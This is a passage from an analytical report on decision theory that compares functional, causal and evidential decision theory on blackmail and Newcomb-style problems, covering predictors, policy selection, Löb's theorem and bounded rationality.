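Schwarz doubts that this can work. In ordinary mathematics, everything follows from a contradiction, so if the procedure had output "refuse", the blackmailer would have both left the victim alone and threatened her. Using probabilities doesn't help, because the victim presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out. Her degrees of belief then break the laws of probability, which the usual mathematical foundations of expected utility require her to obey.

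It is also unclear how much else she should imagine changing when she supposes that her procedure refuses a demand for $1,000. If she should suppose that it also refuses a demand for $300,000, FDT might tell her to refuse the small demand because of the benefits of refusing the large one.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty of reasoning about impossible suppositions technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians discuss what would follow if a conjecture were false, even though its falsity may turn out to be a contradiction. An FDT agent also doesn't need a complete theory of such suppositions. It only needs to answer questions such as how a particular predictor's forecast would change if its decision procedure had a different output, and people are fairly good at noticing when others are predicting them.

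The comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks, because they don't know whether the conjecture is true, whereas a victim may know what her procedure outputs. Demski points to logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims without assuming that the reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs. He says it has so far produced only something closer to EDT. He thinks the problem would seem damning if another theory could avoid it, but he doubts any can, since even EDT has to deal with agents who can prove what they will do. He also argued that CDT faces the problem because physics is mathematics, but later withdrew that argument.

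Schwarz asks why the supposition has to be impossible. The victim could suppose that she is the kind of person who refuses, which is possible, since such people exist. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar idea, in which an agent imagines using a different decision procedure. They concluded that this doesn't help, because the predictor has modelled the agent's actual procedure, and the agent would still have to work out what the predictor would have done if that procedure had behaved differently.

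An advantage of Schwarz's version is that the victim can look at how the blackmailer treats actual refusers. But refusers may receive fewer threats for a reason other than their refusal, such as having less money. A rich woman who decides to refuse will still be as attractive a target in that respect. To know which differences between her and the refusers would disappear if she changed her policy, she needs the kind of map that FDT takes as given.

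### Whether a confused blackmailer is copying the victim's reasoning

To draw that map, the victim has to know which other processes share her procedure. MacAskill argues that there is no fact of the matter about whether two physical processes implement the same function. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. The two run different algorithms if the sign means the same in both countries, but the same algorithm if the foreign sign means "positive".

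If we can interpret the symbols freely enough, almost anything could count as running the victim's procedure. MacAskill suggests that part of the US economy might happen to match it, and an FDT agent would then have to imagine the economy changing along with the agent's decision.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, the July 2026 post that recast Bomb as a ransomware attack, tries to avoid both this problem and impossible suppositions. The agent starts with CDT's recommendation. It then looks for processes in the world that match its own decision-making, allowing for differences in labels, and asks whether it could do better by treating their outputs as tied to its own. It weights each match by the probability that it is real, and follows CDT if it finds nothing useful. The two calculators match if the agent allows for the minus sign. The US economy doesn't matter because nobody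 has found a match there that an agent could exploit.

Looking for matches works well if the blackmailer has a copy of the victim's code, because she can see that changing her output would change his forecast. It is much harder if his reasoning is confused. Suppose he starts to imagine how she would respond, mixes her up with his former wife, loses his temper and sends the letter. Some of her reasoning may have entered his, but there may be no definite answer to what he would have done if she were disposed to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that FDT agents will need to answer only simple questions about predictors, but this question isn't simple.

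A blackmailer's errors are easier to handle when they are consistent. If he always gets his forecasts backwards, he threatens refusers and spares payers. He is like the foreign calculator, and the victim can allow for the reversal by adopting a policy of paying. If his mistakes follow no pattern, she finds no match, and the pragmatic version again recommends paying a sincere threat because CDT recommends it.

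In intermediate cases, she has to estimate how likely it is that his forecast follows her reasoning. Suppose that if it does, refusing would have prevented the threat, and that if it doesn't, she suffers the full damage by refusing now. By the post's rule, she should refuse only if she puts the chance that it does above 1 − c/D. That is 90 per cent for a demand of $10,000 backed by $100,000 of damage, and 99.9 per cent in the mechanical blackmail. Few people in her position could be that sure, because he confuses her with his former wife.

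The pragmatic version therefore gives an answer where Yudkowsky and Soares's formula has no map to use, although a critic could fairly describe it as CDT with an exception for predictors. Its advice also depends on what the victim can discover. The post accepts that agents who differ in their ability to find matches will rightly make different decisions, so two people could get the same letter from the same blackmailer and one should refuse while the other should pay.

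## A blackmailer who cannot work out what the victim will do

A sane blackmailer may have too little time or computing power to follow the victim's reasoning. In some problems, having more computing power than the blackmailer makes the victim do worse.

### When the victim can predict the predictor

Gary Drescher stated the puzzle known as "agent simulates predictor" in April 2010, on a mailing list about decision theory. He had distilled it from versions of the prisoner's dilemma that Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, and others had already discussed. It is Newcomb's problem, except that the agent can simulate the predictor completely, while the predictor can't simulate the agent in detail. She relies instead on a general understanding of how the agent decides and how much computing power it has.

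The agent therefore works out whether the opaque box is full. It then gives that answer a probability of one, whatever it supposes about its own choice, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better. The predictor can't reproduce the agent's simulation of her, but she can follow this short argument and predict that it will take both boxes. She leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

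*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* works through two formal versions, in which each side searches for proofs about the other. One side uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and can search through proofs of any length. The other side can search only up to a fixed length of proof, but it uses ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that PA never proves anything false.

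If the agent has ZFC and the predictor has PA, the agent can prove that it takes one box exactly when the predictor can prove that it does. It then proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000, and takes one box. If they swap, the agent has more computing power and can check what the predictor's limited search will find. Depending on whether that search leads the predictor to fill the box, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 or $1,000. It takes both in either case, and the predictor can prove this quickly.

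The losing agent's reasoning is lopsided, though one could defend it on the grounds that the agent's axioms don't imply that the predictor's are consistent. The agent can prove that taking one box would yield nothing but can't prove that it would yield $1,000,000, even though a predictor who foresaw that choice would have filled the box.

### The same problem as blackmail

Suppose a blackmailer demands $10,000, threatens $100,000 of damage, and would lose $5,000 by carrying out the threat. He has one minute to examine the victim's decision procedure. If he can't tell what she would do, he needs a default. A bold blackmailer threatens unless he can prove that she would refuse, while a cautious one threatens only if he can prove that she would pay. With these stakes, the bold policy is profitable if more than a third of the victims he can't predict would pay.

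The victim can think for a day, which is long enough to reproduce every step of the blackmailer's one minute of reasoning. She finds out everything she can and then chooses the best reply. Against a bold blackmailer, she discovers that he will not prove within his minute that she would refuse, so he will threaten her. She treats this as a settled mathematical fact and pays the $10,000 because refusing would cost her $100,000.

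A cautious blackmailer may threaten her too. He can't follow a day of her reasoning, but he may be able to prove in a few lines that she will work out his move and make the best reply. A victim whose whole procedure is "refuse every demand" would be safe from both blackmailers, since either could read it quickly.

Refusing after a day's thought is no substitute for refusing in a way that he can read:

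| What the blackmailer can tell in a minute | Bold blackmailer | Cautious blackmailer |
|---|---|---|
| She would refuse | No threat | No threat |
| She would pay | Threat; she loses $10,000 | Threat; she loses $10,000 |
| Nothing, and in fact she would refuse | Threat; she loses $100,000 | No threat |
| Nothing, and in fact she would pay | Threat; she loses $10,000 | No threat |

The bold blackmailer takes a victim's likely response into account when he can predict it, and otherwise blackmails her regardless. If a victim has no way to make her refusal predictable to him, all three theories recommend paying.

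This case fits poorly with the idea of a fair problem, in which only the agent's behaviour matters. Two victims who would both refuse get different treatment because the blackmailer can follow only one victim's reasoning. A defender of FDT could set the case aside for that reason, although the blackmailer isn't singling out followers of any theory. He lacks time, as most real blackmailers do, so a theory that excluded him would offer little guidance on ordinary threats.

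FDT's recommendation is less clear when the victim can predict the blackmailer better than he can predict her. If the map of dependences has an arrow from her procedure to the conclusion he reaches in one minute, the threat disappears when she supposes that her output is "refuse", so she refuses. If she has computed his conclusion and entered it in the map as a known fact, there is no such arrow, and she pays. FDT's formula takes the map as given, so it doesn't determine which map is right.

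Soares and Fallenstein describe an earlier procedure that searches for proofs instead of using the map. It lists the possible outcomes from best to worst and looks for a policy that provably leads to each one. In the stock-trading case, the outcomes are 0, −100 and −150 million dollars, so it first looks for a policy that leads to 0. It can't prove that paying does, but it can prove that refusing does, because the blackmailer's copy of the code would refuse as well. It therefore refuses without considering the other outcomes.

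If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, the victim can prove that refusing would keep him away. Soares and Fallenstein warn that the necessary proofs may be missing when other agents are searching for proofs about what the decision procedure will do. The bold blackmailer searches for such proofs. Even if the victim would refuse, he may not be able to prove it in a minute, so she can't prove that refusing would keep him away.

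### Winning by being the weaker predictor

Soares and Fallenstein also retell a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which a person extracts money from a machine that is a far better predictor, without making any explicit threat. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise neither gets anything. The person has heard that the machine predicts very well, and reasons that it will foresee a 9 and reply with a 1. The person therefore writes 9, and the machine, which can simulate this reasoning, writes 1.

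Some participants in the early forum debate saw nothing odd here. They thought the problem simply stipulates an opponent who demands $9, so the machine should treat the demand as fixed, as if it were facing a rock, and take its dollar. Others replied that the demand comes from reasoning about how the machine decides, and that the person writes 9 only because the machine will give way to whatever demand it foresees.

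*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a smaller version of the game, with numbers from 0 to 3. Writing 2 pays the weaker player $2 if the other player foresees it and writes 1, but nothing if the other player expects a 1 and writes 2. Writing 1 pays $1 either way. Writing 2 therefore pays more on average if the other player predicts correctly more than half the time, so the advantage doesn't require a superhuman opponent.

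The commenters disagreed about what produces this outcome. One held that the weaker player has in effect made a binding commitment, since the stronger player can rule out every other move. Another answered that making a move in a game isn't a commitment. A third pointed out that the outcome would be the same if one player showed a number and left the room before the other chose.

That comparison explains the result without appealing to stupidity. The result arises because one side's choice becomes an input to the other's, as it does when the blackmailer binds himself first. A car with a rock on its accelerator wins at chicken for the same reason.

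### Choosing the policy before making the deduction

On the updateless view, the victim should choose her policy before she works out what the blackmailer will do. Suppose she decides to refuse in her first ten seconds of thought. The blackmailer has a minute to think, so he can reproduce that reasoning. He sees that she will refuse and leaves her alone. She may still work out his move later, but her answer won't depend on it.

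Demski gave this idea a mathematical form in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The agent briefly runs a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them as it computes. The agent then uses these rough beliefs to choose a policy, a program that takes the results of a much longer run and returns an action. In Drescher's problem, the predictor thinks for longer than the short run but not as long as the long one. She can therefore reproduce the choice of policy, so the agent does best by choosing a policy that takes one box.

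If the predictor fills the box whenever she thinks the agent is at least 95 per cent likely to take only one box, the agent can choose a policy of taking only one box slightly more than 95 per cent of the time. In the termite problem and similar problems, the method leads the agent to refuse to pay.

The method needs a rule for how much thinking to do before choosing a policy, and Demski offers none. If the agent chooses too late, it already knows what the opponent will do, but if it chooses too early, it barely understands its situation and may base its policy on absurd beliefs. Demski calls the method "a dirty trick" for this reason. The results are also asymptotic, so they describe what the agent converges to over an endless series of ever larger problems and guarantee nothing about a particular letter.

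A commenter on the post warned that an AI system that sets aside too much of its reasoning might hand control to entities that its designers don't think exist, while one that sets aside too little would miss chances to coordinate with others. *Predictable Exploration* considers adding stages, so that the agent first decides how to decide how to decide, but this leaves open which stage is the earliest one fit to be given any power.

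When a blackmail victim should settle on a policy depends partly on how much of her reasoning the blackmailer can reproduce. If she takes ten seconds to choose, a blackmailer who can reproduce ten seconds of her thought can predict her policy, but one who can reproduce only a second of it can't. The less he can reproduce, the less she can think before choosing if she wants him to foresee her answer. If he can't predict her at all, no policy deters him, and she should pay.

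She might try to allow for this by choosing the policy "refuse, unless I later deduce that he would threaten me anyway". But she will later deduce that the bold blackmailer threatens her, so he can infer from this policy that she would pay. She needs to distinguish a threat he would make whatever her policy was from one he makes because her policy allows her to pay, and that takes more thought than she can manage in ten seconds.

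In the comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, one reader proposes a simpler rule. An agent should act on what it deduces, but choose its policy without regard to what it observes. It would then never have a reason to avoid thinking, though the reader admits that it loses in cases that depend on its own deductions. A victim who follows this rule refuses a perfect predictor whose forecast she can't compute, but pays the bold blackmailer because she can compute his minute of thinking.

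The post raises two objections. First, philosophers, notably Quine, have denied that there is a sharp line between what we learn by reasoning and what we learn by observation. Second, even if all capable agents drew the line in the same place, some might still exploit those who act on their deductions. The reader accepts the loss, but adds that the agent could sometimes protect itself with an ordinary commitment. The author doubts this, because the agent would have to choose the commitment before it had thought much about anything.

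### A blackmailer who simulates the victim badly

Some blackmailers try to predict the victim's response but get it wrong. A forum commenter described a stupid man with a big gun who would give in to all kinds of blackmail, assumes everybody thinks as he does, and shoots if anything surprises him. Such a man threatens people who would never give in, and explaining game theory to him is unlikely to help.

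Suppose a blackmailer usually predicts correctly what the victim will do, but with probability w he assumes she would do what he would do in her place. If he would pay, he threatens a payer every time and a refuser with probability w. In that case w is equivalent to a fallible predictor's error rate, so FDT recommends refusing the $10,000 demand when w is below 10 per cent.

If the blackmailer would refuse in the victim's place, he expects refusal whenever he consults his own feelings, and so makes no threat. Refusers get no threats, and payers get fewer than they would from an accurate predictor. A blackmailer's habit of assuming that others resemble him is therefore dangerous to refusers only if he would pay in their place.

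The blackmailer may also be right that the victim resembles him. If they decide by the same procedure, he can predict her well by imagining himself in her place. Under FDT, his lapses then count as accurate simulations of her decision. When she supposes that her procedure refuses, she should also suppose that he imagines refusing and therefore leaves her alone.

A blackmailer can also err if he runs a good simulation but has to stop it early. Many victims first notice that paying is better than having the threat carried out, and only later consider how their policy affects whether they are threatened. If the simulation of such a victim ends halfway through, it will show her inclined to pay. Like the victim with a day to think, she is protected by her refusal only if she reaches it early enough for him to see it.

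If victims pay blackmailers who can't predict their responses, a blackmailer who could predict them may prefer not to. A ransomware operator often has no way to assess how a particular company will respond. But an operator who avoided finding out because victims pay blackmailers who can't predict them would be self-committed rather than bounded.

### From mere correlation to full prediction

Real predictors seldom run anything like the victim's algorithm. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill gives examples from Newcomb's problem, where the predictor needs only to do better than chance. She might know only that the Scots tend to take one box and the English two. She might know how the agent has behaved in the past, or have painted the transparent box in the agent's favourite colour. On the natural reading, FDT treats these as mere correlations and recommends taking both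 boxes, although the appeal of taking one box was supposed to motivate the theory.

MacAskill then argues that FDT's advice must change abruptly somewhere between a mere correlation and a full prediction. In one case, a physical process, such as the lesion in the smoking problem, makes people inclined to take one box and also causes the money to be there. No one is predicting anything, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. In another case, the process works through a second person, who sees from it what the agent is inclined to do and fills the box accordingly. FDT's supporters will presumably want to call this a prediction and take one box. Between these two cases are others in which the second person only partly understands what they are doing, or doesn't understand it at all.

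One can also leave out the go-between and gradually make the process itself more complicated until it is a predictor. MacAskill argues that at some point a tiny physical change must switch FDT's recommendation, and that it is hard to believe so small a change could affect what is rational.

Every theory that compares expected values has points at which its advice switches. FDT, for example, switches from refusing to paying when a fallible blackmailer's error rate passes c/D. The two options are worth the same at such a point, so slightly misjudging which side one is on loses almost nothing. At MacAskill's switch, by contrast, the value of refusing can jump. Suppose a blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay and one refuser in 100. If his forecast depends on the victim's procedure, a policy of refusing loses $1,000 on average. If he is responding to a trait that is merely correlated with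 paying, a victim who has the trait gets the letter anyway, and refusing loses her $100,000. The record of whom he threatened is the same in both cases. If dependence is all or nothing, the value of refusing changes by $99,000 at the point where one case becomes the other.

### How pragmatic FDT answers

Pragmatic FDT, the 2026 proposal that avoids defining when two algorithms are the same, addresses this in four steps. The agent takes CDT's advice as a baseline, searches for likely matches between its own decision process and others, works out the best policy for each match, and adopts such a policy only if it beats the baseline. A match may cover only part of the two processes' behaviour, such as how two negotiators from the same culture respond to a low offer. When working out each policy, the agent weights the match by the probability that it is real and assumes that the world otherwise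 behaves as CDT models it.

The evidence for a match can be strong or weak. A faithful copy of the agent, or the same code on another machine, hardly needs checking. With less transparent processes, the agent can try varied inputs and look for one that produces different outputs. If somebody claims a record of successful predictions, the agent can test the claim with randomised trials, which help to distinguish a predictor who follows the agent's reasoning from one who relies on a gene or nationality.

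Under the proposal, the advice in Newcomb's problem changes more than once as predictors become more sophisticated. If the predictor goes by nationality, there is no usable match, so the agent takes both boxes. If the predictor is a perceptive person going by gut feeling, the match is usually too weak, and the agent again takes both. If the predictor simulates the agent, the agent takes one box. But an agent clever enough to detect whether it is in the simulation takes one box there and two in reality.

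For the $10,000 demand backed by $100,000 of damage, the corresponding advice is as follows.

| How the blackmailer chooses whom to threaten | Usable match? | Pragmatic FDT's advice once a sincere threat arrives |
|---|---|---|
| By nationality | No | Pay |
| By a shrewd sense of character | Only if the victim is more than 90% sure of it | Usually pay |
| By simulating the victim | Yes | Refuse |
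| By simulating a victim who can tell when she is simulated | Yes | Refuse in the simulation, pay in reality |

The victim in the last row, who refuses in the simulation but pays in reality, does best. The blackmailer sees her refuse in the simulation and normally leaves her alone. If he mistakenly threatens one in 100 of the victims who refuse in the simulation, she loses $100 on average, compared with $1,000 for a victim who also refuses in reality.

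The weighting in the third step removes the sudden jump in value. If we ignore the blackmailer's small error rate, a victim who is 89 per cent sure of the match expects to lose $11,000 by refusing, and one who is 91 per cent sure expects to lose $9,000. Paying costs $10,000, so the advice changes from paying to refusing where the two options are worth about the same. MacAskill can reply that there is no fact for these probabilities to be about. Under the proposal, however, a match is something the agent can build and test, as engineers do when they check that two programs give the same results.

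That is a reasonable answer about code. For the go-between who only half understands, it replaces a sudden change in the world with a gradual change in the victim's confidence, and leaves open what would make her confidence correct. The victim also still treats two blackmailers with identical records differently, which some critics of FDT reject even when the mechanism is clear.

An agent must also be able to carry out the policy it finds. A frightened victim may see that she would be safe if the blackmailer foresaw that she would refuse, but also know that she would give in. Her best available policy might then be to hand the decision to a stubborn lawyer, if the blackmailer can foresee that too.

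### Does the default mean paying?

The post that introduced pragmatic FDT also claims that when others try to extort the agent through reasoning about predictions, the agent declines to act on the match and goes back to CDT. This is puzzling, because CDT recommends paying blackmailers. In the post's own ransomware version of Bomb, the company that follows CDT pays, while the one that follows FDT refuses.

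The claim makes sense for extortion in which paying has no causal effect on the harm. Suppose a man tells the victim that he simulated her yesterday. If the simulated victim refused to send him $10,000, he has already arranged $100,000 of damage, and nobody can now prevent it. A CDT victim keeps her money, since sending it would not affect the damage. The extortionist can get her to pay only if she treats her choice as tied to the simulation's.

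Paying stops the harm in an ordinary threat, so a victim who reverts to CDT pays unless the threat is probably a bluff. A pragmatic FDT victim refuses the mechanical blackmailer because she has found a match between her decision and his forecast and acts on it. She finds no such match with the bold blackmailer, who can't predict her decision, so she pays him.

Even in the special kind of extortion, the four steps don't guarantee resistance. The victim drops the match only if acting on it does no better than the baseline, which depends on how likely she thinks the man is to have already arranged the damage. If she puts that at 5 per cent, keeping her money has an expected cost of $5,000, which is less than the $10,000 demand, so she ignores him. If she puts it at 50 per cent, the expected cost is $50,000, and she will pay if she is sure of the match.

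The low estimate may also be wrong. If the man is sincere and his simulation is accurate, a victim who keeps her money will certainly suffer the damage. According to the post, a CDT agent can't believe in a reliable predictor of its own choices, so CDT is a poor source for the baseline in this case. Whether the victim should pay depends on whether the man would have arranged the scheme against someone who was going to refuse, and the comparison with CDT's estimate doesn't address that.

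### Programs that prove things about each other

Mathematicians have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which both players are programs that read each other's code. Their main tool is Löb's theorem, which applies to any formal system at least as strong as Peano arithmetic (PA). For any statement P, if the system can prove "if P has a proof in the system, then P is true", it can prove P.

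The standard application is a prisoner's dilemma between two programs that each search for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperate if and only if they find one. If there is a proof that both cooperate, then both will cooperate, and the proof system they use can prove this conditional. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both cooperate, so both searches succeed.

Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for systems with limited memory and processing speed, and applies it to bounded agents that write proofs about themselves and one another. For the result to apply, the search limits must be high enough and each program must have access to the other's code.

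The result is about cooperation, but the same reasoning applies to threats when the bold or cautious blackmailer faces a victim who also decides by looking for proofs. A timid victim pays unless she can prove that no threat is coming, and a stubborn victim refuses unless she can prove that one is. The table is an original derivation, which assumes that both sides use the same consistent axioms and can search without limit.

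| | Bold blackmailer | Cautious blackmailer |
|---|---|---|
| Timid victim | No threat | No threat |
| Stubborn victim | Threat, refusal and damage | Threat and payment |

Two of these results follow from Löb's theorem, which also lets two programs cooperate. When the bold blackmailer meets the timid victim, a proof of "he holds back and she would refuse" would make both parts true, so by the theorem the proof exists. When the cautious blackmailer meets the stubborn victim, the same argument applies to "he threatens and she pays", so she ends up paying.

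In the other two cases both searches fail, because succeeding would require the system to prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed is impossible. Each side then follows its default. In one case, the bold blackmailer threatens and the stubborn victim refuses, which is the worst outcome for both. In the other, the cautious blackmailer does nothing, so the timid victim, who would have paid, is never threatened.

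The outcomes in the table change when the two players have unequal abilities. If the stubborn victim can search much further than the bold blackmailer, she can check that his search fails, prove that a threat is coming, and pay. Her computing power saves her from the $100,000 loss, but she faces Drescher's problem again. The timid victim is also no longer safe if the cautious blackmailer's axioms are strong enough to prove that hers are sound. He can reason that once he threatens her, she will never find a proof that he won't, and so will pay. He can prove by Löb's theorem that she pays, so he threatens her.

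These results give a blackmailer no reason to run such a program. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so each can gain from a program that can verify the other's cooperation. But a blackmailer who leaves the victim alone gets nothing. If he threatens without searching for proofs, both the timid and the stubborn victim can foresee the threat, and both pay.

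In their theory of bounded inductive rationality, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer drop the assumption that an agent can work out everything that follows from what it knows. They consider an agent that faces a long series of decision problems, including games against other agents. Roughly, the theory requires the agent to keep testing every strategy it can compute efficiently and follow the ones that deliver the rewards they promise. They prove that such agents can settle into a wide range of stable patterns when they play against one another.

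The theory covers only repeated threats, and it doesn't specifically predict that victims would end up refusing. A victim who sometimes refuses could learn whether refusing makes threats rarer, and a blackmailer could learn whether carrying out threats brings in more money, but neither can learn this way from a single threat.

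## A victim who cannot compute the best policy

Victims have limited time and computing power too. A woman who opens a blackmail letter can't list every policy she might have followed, estimate how often each kind of blackmailer would have threatened her under each one, and average the losses, because there are far too many policies. If she distinguishes letters by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the letter uses her name, there are 1,024 kinds of letter and more than 10³⁰⁸ ways of deciding which kinds to pay. An ideal theory on which she should follow the best of these policies seems to give her no usable advice.

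This objection applies to every theory that recommends maximising expected utility. Halpern and Pass (2011) point out in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* that an agent with a probability for every state and a utility for every outcome may still face serious computational problems in maximising expected utility. It may even be hard to work out the outcome of a single act. The difficulty is greatest for FDT, which also requires estimating how the threats would vary with the victim's policy.

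### Whether approximations keep the ranking

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that real agents can't solve the equations of any of the three theories. A realistic model would need a variable for every belief the agent has, and no agent can maximise over all possible actions. Yudkowsky and Soares study ideal agents because they expect bounded versions to have similar relative strengths and weaknesses. They argue that an agent approximating EDT will still behave differently from one approximating CDT.

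That is true, but approximations of two theories can behave differently without preserving the ranking of the exact theories. Suppose a victim is equally likely to attract the attention of any of the four irrational blackmailers discussed earlier, who each demand $10,000 and threaten $100,000 of damage. The table compares the exact theories with two crude rules that a hurried reader might take from them.

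| Rule | Vindictive but shrewd | Reckless, usually backs down | Reckless and sincere | Picks fights with refusers | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact FDT | $2,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $4,500 |
| Exact CDT or EDT | $10,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $6,500 |
| Always pay | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $7,750 |
| Always refuse | $2,000 | $5,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $51,750 |

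Exact FDT does better than exact CDT, but "always refuse" loses nearly seven times as much as "always pay". If the victim faced only the first two men, "always refuse" would cost $3,500 on average and exact CDT $7,500. Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation therefore holds only for some approximations and some populations of blackmailers.

A more cautious approximation, such as pragmatic FDT, follows CDT unless there is clear evidence that the blackmailer chooses victims by how they would respond. A victim who uses this rule and overlooks a shrewd blackmailer loses $10,000, as a CDT victim would. She does worse than a CDT victim only if she wrongly concludes that the blackmailer's choice depends on how she would respond.

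### A standard and a procedure

A defender of an ideal theory can also say that it describes what makes an act right, not how an agent should choose acts. MacAskill draws this distinction in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, where he observes that someone could meet the utilitarian standard in every decision without having heard of utilitarianism, and that learning the theory makes some people worse at meeting it. Similarly, a stubborn woman who has never read decision theory might do what FDT recommends against a shrewd blackmailer, while a nervous student of the subject miscalculates and pays.

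Yudkowsky and Soares write that the formula for EDT can serve as a constraint on the probabilities an agent uses, as advice about how to imagine the alternatives, or as a step-by-step procedure that a person could in principle follow. They treat the formula for CDT the same way. The objection about computing power applies to the procedure, but an agent who can't carry out the procedure may still meet the standard the formula sets.

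This reply works better for CDT than for FDT. CDT judges an act by its expected effects, whatever led the agent to perform it. FDT's formula depends on what would happen if FDT itself, run on the agent's beliefs, had a different output. But the stubborn woman doesn't run FDT. A blackmailer who foresees her refusal is modelling her stubbornness, so his forecast would be the same even if FDT's output were different.

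A defender of FDT who wants to apply its standard to this victim has to put her actual rule into the formula in place of FDT, and ask whether a different output of that rule would have been better for her. This is a natural extension, but it requires deciding what her rule is. If she refuses to pay after a rude letter, she could be following "never pay anyone" or "never pay people who insult me". A blackmailer who has modelled the first rule may treat her differently from one who has modelled the second.

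### When thinking costs money

Game theorists can include the effort of thinking in the game itself. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass 2014) sets out a framework in which each player chooses a computer program instead of a strategy. The player's payoff depends on what the program does and on the resources it uses, such as time or memory. A rival approach from the 1980s restricts players to simple machines instead of lowering their payoffs for using complicated ones.

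Their opening example is a game for one player, who receives a random odd number and is asked whether it is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. If computing were free, the player should test a number of any length and collect the $2. In a version with 31-digit numbers, any program that runs long enough to test the number is charged $2, so a correct answer earns nothing overall. Always guessing "not prime" is worse, because although about 97 per cent of such numbers are not prime, the player would lose about $27 on average. The best program declines without looking at the number.

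In ordinary games, a strategy that is best overall is also best for each input the player might receive. Halpern and Pass point out that this no longer holds when computing reduces the player's payoff. In one example, the player must say whether a number is prime. If it is, the best program for that number just prints "prime", which takes hardly any computing, but the player can't choose that program without already knowing the answer.

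Likewise, a blackmail victim's simple rule isn't shown to be bad just because a different answer might have been better for the particular letter she received. The time and effort of telling such letters apart might have outweighed the benefit. This reason for judging rules before the letter arrives doesn't depend on anyone predicting her answer. CDT's supporters can accept it, since time spent thinking is an ordinary effect of deciding to think.

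The size of the demand also limits how much thought a threat deserves, because a victim who would otherwise pay can save at most that amount by finding a better policy. If her time is worth $20 an hour, she should spend no more than three minutes thinking about Schwarz's $1 demand. A blackmailer who knows this can profit by sending many demands that are each too small to be worth thinking about. But if a victim expects a hundred of them, it is worth spending an hour or two to find one rule for them all.

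Working out how a victim would respond also costs blackmailers money, which affects whether they adapt to individual victims at all. In an example constructed for this report, a blackmailer demands $10,000, would lose $5,000 by carrying out the threat, and can spend $300 to find out how any victim would respond.

| Share of victims who would refuse | The blackmailer's most profitable course |
|---|---|
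| Below 6% | Threaten everyone without studying them |
| 6% to 97% | Study each victim and threaten those who would pay |
| Above 97% | Threaten nobody |

Whether a victim's refusal protects her depends on how many other people refuse. When refusers are rare, identifying them takes more effort than it saves, so the blackmailer behaves like a fixed opponent and a lone refuser gets no protection. If refusers become more common, the blackmailer starts to study people and spares those who would refuse.

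When thinking takes effort, a simple rule can also be rational for someone who could follow a cleverer one. Halpern and Pass consider a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat a known number of times. On the standard analysis both defect throughout, by the same backward reasoning that makes the chain store give in to every competitor. But experiments often find cooperation, which Halpern and Pass explain by assuming that using memory lowers a player's payoff. A player who copies the other's last move does nearly as well as possible, and could do better only by counting the rounds to defect near the end. If the game is long and players care less about later rounds, the extra gain is too small to justify the memory. A sane blackmailer with many victims might likewise carry out every threat because working out when to stop is too much trouble.

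Halpern and Pass don't lower players' payoffs for working out which program is best. They assume that players already know this, which they consider appropriate when the players have enough experience of how the programs perform. A firm that negotiates with ransomware gangs every week may have that experience, but someone who gets one blackmail letter in her life does not. She can't work out the best way to think any more than she can work out the best policy, so she needs to have a rule before the letter arrives.

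### Pride and vengeance

Emotions can supply a rule for a victim who cannot compute the best policy. The proud CDT agent that Schwarz proposes in *On Functional Decision Theory* refuses because it hates to submit, so it doesn't have to work out how blackmailers choose their victims.

Schwarz uses this to answer an argument from evolution. If people who refuse blackmail do better, evolution might seem to have favoured reasoning like FDT's. He replies that evolution could instead have changed what people want, and that CDT agents with a "vengeful streak" seldom face blackmail either. They would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks situations like it practically never arise in our world.

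For a fuller account, he recommends the philosopher Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract*. Skyrms models populations in which successful strategies spread. He shows that a readiness to reject unfair offers can survive, even though each rejection means giving up what was offered, because people seldom have to reject an offer once unfair ones are rare. The same mechanism can weaken the defence against blackmail. Where nobody makes threats, people who would pay do just as well as people who would refuse, so payers can become more common without anyone noticing. Threatening everyone can then become profitable again.

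The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions work as commitments. He imagines a man with a $200 briefcase who, if somebody stole it, would lose $300 in earnings by going to court. A thief who thinks the man cares only about money can take the briefcase safely. If the thief knows the man would be angry enough to go to court anyway, he leaves it alone. The man doesn't need to calculate anything, but his temper has to be visible beforehand and hard to fake.

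An agent who is too proud to pay a fixed blackmailer loses $100,000 instead of $10,000, and her pride doesn't make the threat any less likely. She has made no mistake by her own standards, because she considers submission worse than losing the extra $90,000. But an engineer who gave her this pride to save money has made a mistake, unless fixed blackmailers are rare enough.

Schwarz mentions pride and vengefulness together, but they can lead to different choices. A proud victim hates to submit, whoever is making the demand. A vengeful one wants the blackmailer to suffer. Suppose she values each dollar that he loses, or fails to gain, at w dollars of her own. Refusing leaves him worse off by c + k, since he misses the payment and bears the cost of carrying out the threat. It leaves her worse off by D − c. She therefore refuses when

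w > (D − c)/(c + k).

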